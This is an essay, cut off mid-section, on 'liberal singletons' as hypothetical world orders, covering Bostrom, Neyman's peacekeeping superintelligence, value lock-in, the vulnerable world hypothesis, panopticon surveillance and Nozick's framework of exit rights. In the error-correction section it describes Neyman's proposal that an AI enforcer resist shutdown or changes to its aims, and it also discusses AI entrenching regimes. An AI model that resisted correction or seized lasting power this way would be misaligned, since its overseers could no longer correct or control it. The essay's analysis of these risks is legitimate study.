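# Liberal singletons: one enforcer of peace, many agents free to disagree

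## What a liberal singleton is, and what correcting its mistakes would mean

A liberal singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one agency holds final power and uses it only to uphold a short list of rules. The agency would stop wars and arms races, and within its rules people could argue, worship, trade and live as they liked. Since the 1970s, philosophers, computer scientists and writers on the long-term future have sketched versions of the idea, or parts of it, some with a government at the top and others with an artificial intelligence. Many of them hope that a civilization safe from catastrophe and open to argument would have time to discover its moral mistakes. The worry is that an agency with enough power to keep the peace everywhere could also keep its own mistakes in force.

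### One agency at the top

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, that agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power, since a nuclear-armed member can defy it and it levies no taxes.

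A world government is only one kind of singleton. Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten it, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would treat them together as one agency, even without a headquarters. A moral code could also produce a singleton if its followers favoured one another and could check who complied. Once enough people followed the code, the holdouts would gain by joining, and it might spread until it coordinated the whole world. A government of all the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, because it would have neighbours that it did not control.

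### What makes a singleton liberal

This definition leaves open what the agency does with its strength. Bostrom remarks that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He adds that a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. A totalitarian singleton could have the same sensors and weapons as a liberal one. The two differ in their protected rules, which are the prohibitions and freedoms that the enforcer upholds against everyone. A liberal singleton's rules are few and leave belief, speech and ways of life to the inhabitants, while a totalitarian singleton's rules control all three.

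An enforcer can have great power but a narrow scope. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) imagines an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with the narrow job of maintaining world peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the machine would warn the Russian government that the attack could not succeed. If the warning failed, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. No state has ever had that much power, yet the machine would leave a single murder to the local police. The Soviet Union had far less power but tried to control even what its citizens read. It never managed to stop them from retyping and passing on banned books, but this weakness did not make it liberal.

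Whether a list of prohibitions is short enough for a singleton to count as liberal is a matter of degree. Neyman's machine would also block rival superintelligences, early claims to other star systems, dictatorships that use AI to entrench themselves, and extortion in negotiations between countries. Many people who would accept a ban on invasion might dispute the ban on early claims to other star systems, and each addition to the list builds another moral judgement into the enforcer. Every singleton, however liberal, must also stop its inhabitants from gaining enough power to overthrow it, because a singleton by definition prevents threats to its own supremacy.

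A liberal singleton need not be democratic. It could leave its inhabitants free to say anything but give them no vote on the protected rules. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "liberalism" in the more familiar sense of market economies under democratic government.

### The arms race as a coordination problem

In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. The standard example is an arms race between two states, A and B. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B, with sample numbers from an online tutorial, *The arms race as iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

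| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A gets 3 by disarming and 5 by arming, since arming gives it a military advantage. If B arms, A gets 0 by disarming, because it is open to attack, and 1 by arming. So A does better to arm whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, although both would prefer that both disarm and get 3 each.

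Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that each side needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work. Better intelligence about the rival therefore does not help, and neither does an unenforceable promise to disarm.

An enforcer changes the payoffs. Suppose the numbers are amounts and the enforcer takes 3 points from any state that arms. Arming against a disarmed rival now brings A 2 points instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it gets by disarming. Arming against an armed rival brings −2 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 it gets by disarming. Disarming is now the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect, because a state gains at most 2 by arming rather than disarming. If both states believe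 the penalty is certain, the enforcer never has to impose it.

The model doesn't fit every arms race, so the need for a singleton varies. States that face each other year after year can punish a rival's arming in later rounds, and this threat sometimes sustains cooperation without an enforcer. The threat is less effective when one side could win outright, since the loser may get no later round. The payoff order can also change. For the years after 1962, the tutorial lowers the value of mutual arming to −10 to account for nuclear annihilation. If vulnerability still counts as 0, a state with an armed rival would do better to disarm, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The case for an enforcer is strongest where a new weapon could give one side a decisive victory and the parties have no other way to bind themselves.

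### Value errors and lock-in

People can live in peace and still have bad values. A slaveholder in Virginia in 1800 could know exactly what a whip did to the person he owned and still think it right to own that person. He made a value error, which is a mistake about what is good or right rather than about facts or the means to an end. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths can still use the concept, by counting as errors the values that people would give up after fuller information and argument.

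Societies have abandoned some mistaken values, such as the acceptance of slavery, but slowly and after terrible harm. Lock-in would prevent such corrections. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, uses the term for a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or for a position from which it drifts into such a state. Values, institutions and distributions of power can all lock in. In the article's assessment, lock-in within this century is at least as likely as human extinction.

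The article also contains a thought experiment that shows why permanence matters so much. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If V is the value of the future without either problem, the expected value is 0.99V without the world government and 0.95V with it. The article concludes that the world government is the worse option.

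That verdict depends on the words "at all future times". If the inhabitants could notice the loss and undo it after a century, they would lose 5% of one century out of a future that might last for millions of years. The expected value would then be close to V, and the world government would be the better choice. The figures are invented, but the comparison holds for a wide range of them. The longer the future, the more a singleton's worth depends on its correctability, meaning whether people living under it can find a value error and change course.

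Goldstein and Salib think that writers on the subject exaggerate the danger of lock-in. They point out that an influential argument for this danger assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which they regard as a strong assumption. Their objection gives some reason to doubt that lock-in will happen, but little reason to doubt that it would happen under a singleton, which is such an institution by definition.

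### Three places for an error and four steps to correct it

Value errors in a liberal singleton can arise among its inhabitants, in its protected rules or in its enforcer. The inhabitants may be wrong about how to treat animals, children or digital minds, while the rules leave them free to learn better. Liberal singletons are designed with such errors in mind. The rules themselves may be wrong because they forbid something harmless, permit something terrible or deny standing to beings who ought to have it. An enforcer that applied such rules perfectly would also apply the error. Finally, the enforcer may go wrong even if the rules are good, because its builders gave it a distorted understanding of them or because one party seized control of it for its own ends. Bad rules call for an amendment, but a bad enforcer has to be repaired or replaced, even though it is the strongest power in the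 world.

To correct a mistake in a practice, a rule or the enforcer itself, someone has to notice it, say so, organize others who agree, and change what is at fault.

Noticing mistakes is harder than it sounds. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who suspects that moral knowledge would change his aims, so he deliberately avoids acquiring it. In reply to a similar worry, Goldstein and Salib argue that people who shut out argument are at a disadvantage in competition with those who don't. Their hermit keeps his convictions pure but may die in the desert. This reply works best in a world with many rivals. A singleton has no rivals at the top, so its rulers could lose much less by avoiding unwelcome arguments.

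Free speech secures the second step and helps with noticing and organizing, but it does not secure change. Neyman supposes that the founding agreement for his peacekeeping machine might need to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China's consent, a prospect he calls sad. He also suggests that any later change to the machine's duties should require a consensus of the major powers, because a procedure that is easier to use is also easier to abuse. If the founders adopted both provisions, people everywhere could publish against the exemption, win the public debate and protest, and the exemption would still stand for as long as one major power refused to give it up.

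Organizing raises a difficulty specific to singletons, because a movement to replace the enforcer threatens its supremacy, and the enforcer exists in part to stop such threats. Neyman proposes that the enforcer should resist every attempt to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures the parties agreed on in advance. This protects reformers if the parties foresaw their kind of reform, but otherwise the enforcer may have no way to tell them from usurpers.

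Democracies provide for the fourth step through elections. Goldstein and Salib argue that elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies, and that voters need only see that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out. Democracies can also change their institutions, for example by constitutional amendment. This account explains well how a country recovers from a recession or a failed war, where the voters feel the damage, but it covers value errors less well. Virginia held regular elections in 1800, but enslaved people could not vote in them, and things were not going badly for the men who could. When an error harms only those without a voice, correction has to begin with someone who recognizes the wrong without being harmed by it.

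### Why the question arises about AI

Human institutions have often lost their errors by accident, because rulers die and their successors forget old orders or read them differently. A civilization run by AI, or shared with it, might have no such accidents. Software agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload the original versions to check that their goals have not shifted. *Beyond Existential Risk* infers that a constitution in their charge could last indefinitely. Someone could establish such a lasting regime starting with only temporary power. In the article's example, a dictator secure for only ten years uses that time to gain another twenty, during which he obtains an AI that can make the regime last.

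Goldstein and Salib draw a hopeful lesson from similar premises. If bad policies could become entrenched for longer, and nobody can foresee which policies will turn out badly, then institutions that correct errors become more valuable than they are now. An AI enforcer could in principle preserve those institutions as reliably as it would preserve a mistake. But its founders would have to supply them, and would be writing the amendment procedure before anyone knew which of their own convictions would need amending.

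## Bostrom's peacekeeping singleton and what it must watch

Bostrom wrote his short paper on singletons in 2005 and published it in a philosophy journal the following year. He defined the term and explained what a singleton would be useful for and how it could go wrong. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because human societies have already grown from bands into chiefdoms, nation states and international organizations.

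### Four problems for one agency

Arms races are first on Bostrom's list of problems that a singleton could solve, and he notes that they are costly even when no war follows. The second is a race to settle space. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of such a race, many independent groups burn up the resources they are racing to reach. A singleton could divide the territory in advance, so nobody would gain by hurrying.

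Bostrom also worries about extreme inequality. A state, an elite or a single person with a decisive lead in a technology such as superintelligence could harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He concedes that the winner might itself become a singleton, but argues that people who set one up before anyone had won could arrange a fairer division. His last concern is that evolutionary competition might favour forms of life that multiply successfully but lack most of what makes life worth living. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits competition rewards.

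In Bostrom's view, a singleton that did all this "need not be monolithic", and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. He warns against picturing every singleton as a rigid bureaucracy that meddles in everything. The machine he imagines as a discreet enforcer might even encourage variety among the inhabitants if that served its aims.

However, discretion makes criticism harder, because people may never notice the rules or meet the enforcer. A liberal singleton would therefore have to publish its rules and keep a public record of its interventions, even if it carried them out quietly. It would also have to know who is preparing an attack in order to stop it before it begins, and the less force it wanted to use, the earlier it would have to know.

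### How competition could remove what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution tends towards better forms of life. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. Music, jokes and play may have survived because they helped people attract mates and allies, and they could disappear if they used up resources without bringing any benefit in reproduction.

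His scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload can reproduce as fast as someone can supply another computer. Suppose one kind of upload spends all its earnings on copying itself and doubles its population each year, while another spends a fifth of its earnings on pleasures and grows by only 80% a year. If they start out equal in number, the first kind outnumbers the second by 194 to 1 after fifty years, without any violence. These numbers are invented, but any steady difference in growth eventually has the same effect. Once computers ran short, the uploads that still spent time on friendship and music might no longer earn enough to pay for the computers they run on.

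Outsourcing could have a bleaker result if minds made of software replaced parts of themselves with specialist programs that did the same work better. After enough replacements, such a mind would no longer be a person, yet it would compete more successfully than before. Bostrom imagines this process ending in an economy that still invents and builds but has nobody conscious in it. The scenario assumes that a more efficient process could do anything conscious experience does, and nobody knows whether that is true. If every intelligent system that monitors itself is conscious, competition could not remove consciousness, though it might still remove joy.

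Individual choice can't stop such a process, because people who refuse to change leave fewer copies. Bostrom proposes changing the incentives, for example by taxing minds that have given up valuable activities and subsidizing those that keep them. A country that did this alone would fall behind its neighbours, so the policy has to cover everyone. He argues that if the danger is real, only a singleton could carry out the policy.

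Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, supports the argument with a historical example. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he thinks agriculture spread this way. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced, and no one could choose on humanity's behalf.

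According to Assadi, three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Independent parties could also agree to avoid those practices. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside power to enforce the scheme. Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. If competition will decide the future unless one of these conditions holds, multiplying the chances that each fails gives a minimum risk. For example, if there is a 50% chance of having no world government, a 60% chance that coordination then fails, and a 50% chance that defence then offers no strong advantage, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5,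 or 15%. Assadi does not commit to a number, but he shows that dismissing the danger requires being very confident about at least one of the conditions.

Countries today keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, which seems to count against Assadi's view. He gives the example that many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He replies that the present may be unusual. People now have far more than they need to survive, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to work on institutions suited to any one stage of it. Both conditions might end. He adds that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that the Earth can support life.

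### Rivals who want only to grow

Agreements like the one in Alanya work when everyone loses by racing. Two groups of colonists that waste fuel to beat each other to a galaxy would both gain by agreeing to go slower. But an agent that valued expansion for its own sake would have no reason to agree.

Under what writers on AI call the strategy-stealing assumption, agents with better values could save, fight and expand exactly as such a rival does, and then put the resources to better use. The assumption fails if the fastest way to expand destroys what those agents wanted the resources for. An expander might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and people who hoped to live in the first galaxy could not do the same without defeating their purpose. Scruples about lying or exploitation can also be a handicap, and reflection can be too, because a civilization that stops to ask whether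 its values are right may lose ground to one that doesn't.

One reply is that defence may be easier than attack in space. Whoever reached a star system first could protect it with a small part of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more across a huge distance. Good values could then survive without a singleton in the regions their holders reached early. But the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets, and some future weapon might destroy a region without conquering it. Whether a singleton is needed therefore depends partly on physics and engineering that nobody yet understands.

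Even if the evolutionary argument succeeds, it supports a far more intrusive singleton than the arms race argument does. Besides prohibiting attacks, as a peacekeeper must, an enforcer that steers evolution would have to limit how people copy and alter themselves and what kinds of minds they create. Somebody would also have to decide which activities deserve a subsidy. An upload who gave up music because she had found something better would owe the same tax as one who gave it up to compete. If the founders were wrong about what is valuable, their mistake would shape the whole population, including those who might otherwise have grown up to dispute it.

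### What corrects a bad state

Bostrom states the main objection to his own idea, which is that a singleton could turn bad, as any government can, and a whole civilization would turn bad with it. In a world of many states, he writes, several things limit the damage. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of the population may emigrate. Technology and science from abroad may gradually reach the people who stay. More successful societies may serve as a model for reform or revolution. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, because no society would exist outside it.

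Several of these outside correctives operated in the twentieth century. Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January 1979, after the regime had caused the deaths of well over a million people. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who remained could watch West German television. None of this depended on the rulers' goodwill or on any lawful procedure for removing them, so outside correctives are valuable when the error is in the government itself and the lawful procedures may be part of the problem.

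They often fail, though. North Korea has kept the same ruling family since 1948, despite a much richer neighbour that speaks the same language. Invasion has also destroyed many decent governments, and a state may fall behind its competitors because it spent too little on its army and too much on its people. Competition between states rewards power, and a better society is only sometimes a more powerful one. A singleton would therefore give up a corrective that works irregularly and does terrible harm. It would still lose a great deal, because it might have nothing to replace that corrective.

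### Variety inside the singleton

As a remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. If regions had different laws, schools and economic systems, their inhabitants could compare results. People could move from a failing region to a better one, and reformers could point to a neighbour where their proposal had already worked.

This happened under one central government with women's suffrage in the United States. The Territory of Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and other western territories and states followed. By the time the whole country adopted it in 1920, supporters could cite half a century of elections in which women had voted without the predicted disasters.

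Slavery shows where the remedy fails. Free and slave states existed side by side, so Americans could see another way to live within their own country. But under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal officers could seize people who had escaped to a free state and order bystanders to help. A law common to all the states protected the error and closed off escape from it. The country ended slavery only after a civil war, which a peacekeeping singleton would have tried to prevent.

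Internal variety can therefore expose errors in the inhabitants' practices, as long as the central rules allow those practices to vary. It does much less to expose errors in the central rules, because every region lives under them. If the protected rules gave digital minds no legal standing, no region could show the others what happens when digital minds have it. Variety also provides no way to replace a bad enforcer. Bostrom's sentence is about a good singleton, and a bad one could abolish the different societies or make them all alike.

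The remedy also conflicts with one of the reasons for having a singleton. Regions that learn from one another's success are in competition, and competition may favour those that sacrifice what their people value to grow. The enforcer would have to let a successful region attract migrants and imitators but stop it from taking over the rest. It could do this by fixing borders and banning conquest, which would remove the rewards for military strength. Economic pressure would remain, and to limit that too, the enforcer would need to judge which kinds of success deserved imitation.

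### Kant and Caplan on a world state

The fear of a single world state is older than the word "singleton". In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states that would renounce war but keep their independence. He thought that reason pointed towards a world republic, but that states would refuse to join one. He warned that if a single power absorbed all the others, its laws would lose force as its territory grew, and it would become a despotism that destroyed the seeds of good and finally collapsed into anarchy. He thought it was good that differences of language and religion helped keep peoples apart, even though those differences had caused wars.

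Technology affects the two parts of Kant's warning, despotism and anarchy, differently. In 1795 an order from Königsberg took weeks to reach Lisbon, so a world government would have struggled to control its provinces. An enforcer with instant communication and software officials wouldn't have that weakness. The anarchy Kant predicted would be less likely, but a despotism that deserved to fall would also be less likely to collapse.

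The American economist Bryan Caplan took up this second danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Totalitarian governments of the last century weakened partly because leaders died, and the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed much of the system they inherited. These governments also suffered by comparison with freer and richer countries. Caplan argued that longer lives for leaders could remove the first weakness and a world government could remove the second. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for another thousand or more. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if only one country remained.

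These figures are one economist's guesses, and there has never been a world government to check them against. The ratio between them is more informative than either figure alone. Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism would be 250 times as likely under a single world state as in a world that kept its present number of countries. Someone who thinks this ratio is much too high might still accept that the number of countries matters more than most other factors. But his estimate covers all kinds of world state, and a liberal singleton would try to lower the risk by keeping the enforcer's task narrow.

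### When a few prohibitions are not enough

Whether the enforcer's task can stay narrow depends on what it has to prevent. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where people cannot put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

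Bostrom illustrates the idea with an altered history of nuclear physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's version, anyone could make a bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. Even if a government had banned physics, then glass and batteries, and searched people's homes, bombs would probably still have destroyed cities.

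Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital national interests are at stake. People and states have many different motives, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

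The table gives his four types of vulnerability. The last column draws the consequence for an enforcer.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What an enforcer would watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Everyone who can obtain the means |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first | Governments and their arsenals |
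| 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster | Global warming far worse than the real one | Emissions, usually after the fact |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes an accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Watching helps little, since careful people would also go ahead |

A peacekeeper that deals only with type 2a can leave most people alone. For the first-strike example, Bostrom suggests that a global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspect them as intrusively as necessary. The inspectors would visit laboratories, missile silos and uranium plants. Neyman's peacekeeping machine, which would leave a single murder to the local police, suits this kind of world. If one person could kill a million people with kitchen equipment, the machine could no longer separate war from murder and would have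 to monitor kitchens too.

Other responses to type 1 are weak. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die, and censorship doesn't stop others from rediscovering a secret. Making people more peaceful also helps little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from type 1 by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the new weapon would be, so he treats it as roughly equally likely that one user could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The range from a million to all of humanity covers almost four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be users amounts to only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it makes the difference in about 8% of the range.

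### Watching everyone

That leaves what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means stopping people before they act. To show how far it might go, he describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Other monitors watch the officers. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on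 purpose.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the whole world could live under this system for less than 1% of world output. Whether the share is below 1% depends on how one measures output. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the system would have cost roughly $1.08 trillion. That was about 0.8% of world output adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, but about 1.2% at market exchange rates. Money would be a weak obstacle by either measure, since governments spent about 2% of world output on their militaries that year. Bostrom also thinks the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

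Mistakes could do more harm. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in 2019 meant at least 7,700 people. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, imprisoning all 7,700 would mean imprisoning 770,000 innocent people as well. One argument for better surveillance is that it could reduce the need to guess who is a plotter.

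A singleton could use the panopticon to enforce only one rule, a ban on weapons that can destroy cities, so a short list of prohibitions doesn't guarantee a modest enforcer. How much it has to watch depends on how easily people can break the rules, how much damage one violation can do and how closely the preparations resemble ordinary life. Even if the founders write few rules, the singleton may need to watch more later, because the founders can't control what future biologists discover.

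A community could not opt out either. Bostrom reasons that if a single act could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, because it valued their freedom or because its constitution protected privacy, would endanger everyone else. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Under such a singleton, regions could differ in religion, property law and education, but none could let people live without the tag. The variety that is supposed to expose mistakes would not extend to the enforcer's most intrusive rule.

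### What monitoring does to dissent

The panopticon would change dissent even though it would make no opinion illegal. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Despotic governments could protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. People who believed everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional, since one remark could expose them to an outraged crowd or ruin their careers.

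The earliest steps towards correcting a value error are especially vulnerable to surveillance. A person who begins to doubt a common practice usually tries the thought on a friend before defending it in public, and the first version is often clumsy or wrong. Free speech protects the public defence, but it doesn't give people the privacy to prepare it. Organizing also becomes riskier, because a record of everyone's meetings shows who belongs to a movement before its members choose to announce it. Soviet readers could retype banned books because no policeman was in the room. With a camera around each typist's neck, a government could stop them just by changing the monitoring software's instructions. Encryption wouldn't help, since the camera would film the keyboard and the screen.

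Bostrom's argument is meant to justify only the power to suppress acts that are strongly condemned by a very large majority, including most people in power. Mass murder easily meets that standard, but so might acts that later generations admire. In Virginia in 1800, helping a slave escape was a crime, and almost everyone in power condemned it. Perfect enforcement of the law would have stopped the escapes, which helped teach people elsewhere what slavery was like. A protected rule against mass murder wouldn't have stopped them. The danger comes from building a system that can enforce any rule and then trusting every future government to use it only against mass murder.

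### Bostrom's reservations and his critics

Bostrom shares much of this worry. He writes that a global government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show a better way. He also mentions that officials so far from ordinary people might seem less legitimate and drift away from the public interest. He leaves open whether the world should have stronger surveillance and global governance. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in their favour, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis.

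Bostrom discusses building the system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. A government that waited for a clear threat might have only days or hours to respond, and a worldwide network would take years to build. But a standby system has its own dangers, which he describes as "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance and civil liberties, who warned in 2013 that even cameras activated only by warrant would be hard to dismantle and would tempt later officials acting from panic, malice or misplaced confidence. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis. That is possible, but the careful system could also make the worse one easier to introduce, since the cameras would already be there.

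He also suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before it operates and officials see only the information they need. This would make capture harder, because no single party could turn the whole system on its critics. But it would work only while the parties remained independent, and under a singleton they would all be subject to the same supreme power.

Some readers worried less about the system than about how others would read the paper. In the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, which concerned an early draft, one commenter recommended the paper but asked for changes to the passage on freedom tags. The commenter understood the passage as an extreme hypothetical but predicted that people would report it as a policy recommendation. This criticism does not affect the paper's argument.

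A more substantial objection is that universal surveillance, if it felt like tyranny, might radicalize a few people who would otherwise have lived peacefully, and with a type 1 weapon a few might be enough. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would make only a small difference. If that is right, doubling it should make little difference either. The objection is stronger against an oppressive system than against one that most people accept, so even a government concerned only with safety has a reason to avoid oppression.

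The definition of devastation raises a harder problem. Losing 15% of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but civilization could probably recover. Europe lost a larger share of its people in the Black Death and recovered within a few centuries. A captured singleton with complete surveillance might never lose power. Anyone who cares about the distant future would therefore need a stronger case for the panopticon than the hypothesis supplies, such as evidence that the black ball would cause extinction or permanent ruin. Bostrom names this stronger version but sets it aside. He considers the lower threshold sufficient because people who distrust surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. They might well accept it, but if the system could never be removed, they would also be deciding for all later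 generations.

For the near term, Bostrom recommends narrower measures. Biology laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds and track dangerous materials. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. These measures focus monitoring on a few points that a dangerous project has to pass through, much as nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Bostrom cautions that they cover only some cases and may stop working as techniques become easier. While they work, an enforcer can inspect DNA suppliers without monitoring their customers' private conversations.

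## Free communities under one guarantor of exit: Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander

Bostrom suggested in a single sentence that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it. Three other writers have worked out in more detail how communities with opposed values could live side by side under one peacekeeper: the philosopher Robert Nozick in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. None of them was writing about singletons, but their designs can be extended to a whole world. All three depend on people's freedom to leave one community for another, which becomes an exit right when an authority enforces it.

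One case shows how the designs differ. Suppose 2,000 people settle in a remote valley to live by their faith. They ban outside books, broadcasts and visitors, and teach their children that nobody lives beyond the mountains. The founders chose this life after seeing other ways of life. Leah, a founder's granddaughter, is sixteen and unhappy, and has never heard that there is anywhere else to go.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

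Most readers know Nozick's book for its defence of a minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud. In the last part, Nozick argues for the same state in a different way, starting with a thought experiment. Imagine that you can create any world and fill it with anyone you like. Its inhabitants can do the same, so they may stay with you or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants may leave in turn. Nozick calls a world an association if all its inhabitants may leave, and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another lasting association that he would rather live in.

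You could not be an absolute monarch in a stable association, because your subjects would all leave for an otherwise identical one without you. More generally, an association breaks up whenever each member of some group within it would do better if the group lived on its own. Competition also protects newcomers. Suppose a village grows 90 units of food without you and 100 with you. It gains by admitting you as long as it gives you less than 10 units. If it offers 6, another village where you would add just as much can offer 8, and the villages keep raising their offers until you receive nearly everything you add.

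Nozick admits that his argument is informal and that stable associations might not exist. If a community of n members produced a total benefit of n² and shared it equally, each member would get n. People in a community of 100 would then do better in one of 200, and better still in one of 400, so no community would be stable.

Nozick also forbids anyone to create inhabitants with wants that the creator knows will favour his own world, even indirectly, through an upbringing that produces those wants. Otherwise you could imagine into existence people whose greatest wish is to be your slaves, and they would never leave. The elders of the valley do to Leah's generation what this rule forbids. The fact that people stay in a community is good evidence that it treats them well only if the community did not manufacture their wish to stay.

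### Finding good communities by trial

On Earth, the nearest thing to these imagined worlds would be a society with many kinds of community, which people could found, join if the members admitted them, and leave. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework. One of his arguments for it is based on how much people differ. He lists several dozen people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Buddha and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether any one society would be best for all of them. The argument works even if each person has an objectively best life, as long as those lives differ too much for one kind of community to suit them all.

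Another of Nozick's arguments works even if one kind of society is best for everyone, and it bears more directly on correcting mistakes. He contrasts thinking out the best society and then building it, which he calls using a design device, with starting from many candidates and eliminating the bad ones, which he calls using a filter device. Filtering takes less knowledge, including less knowledge of what is good. For example, someone who couldn't draft a constitution can still tell that she is miserable in a commune.

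Under the framework, people would try out communities and leave or alter the ones they found defective. Some communities would empty, some would split, and others would attract members and imitators. As life improved, people would reject arrangements they had once accepted as the best available, and their ideas for new communities would often improve too. People who keep records can also retry an old arrangement when conditions change, whereas evolution can't easily bring back a mutation that died out.

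Nozick's list of possible experiments includes the kibbutz, the Israeli collective settlement, and its history gives some support to his argument. Many kibbutzim once raised children in communal houses, where they slept apart from their parents. Parents and grown children complained, some families left, and one kibbutz after another gave up the practice without anyone outside having to forbid it. By the end of the 1990s almost none kept it. But kibbutz members could read newspapers, visit relatives in Tel Aviv and see how other parents lived.

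### What Nozick's authority would do

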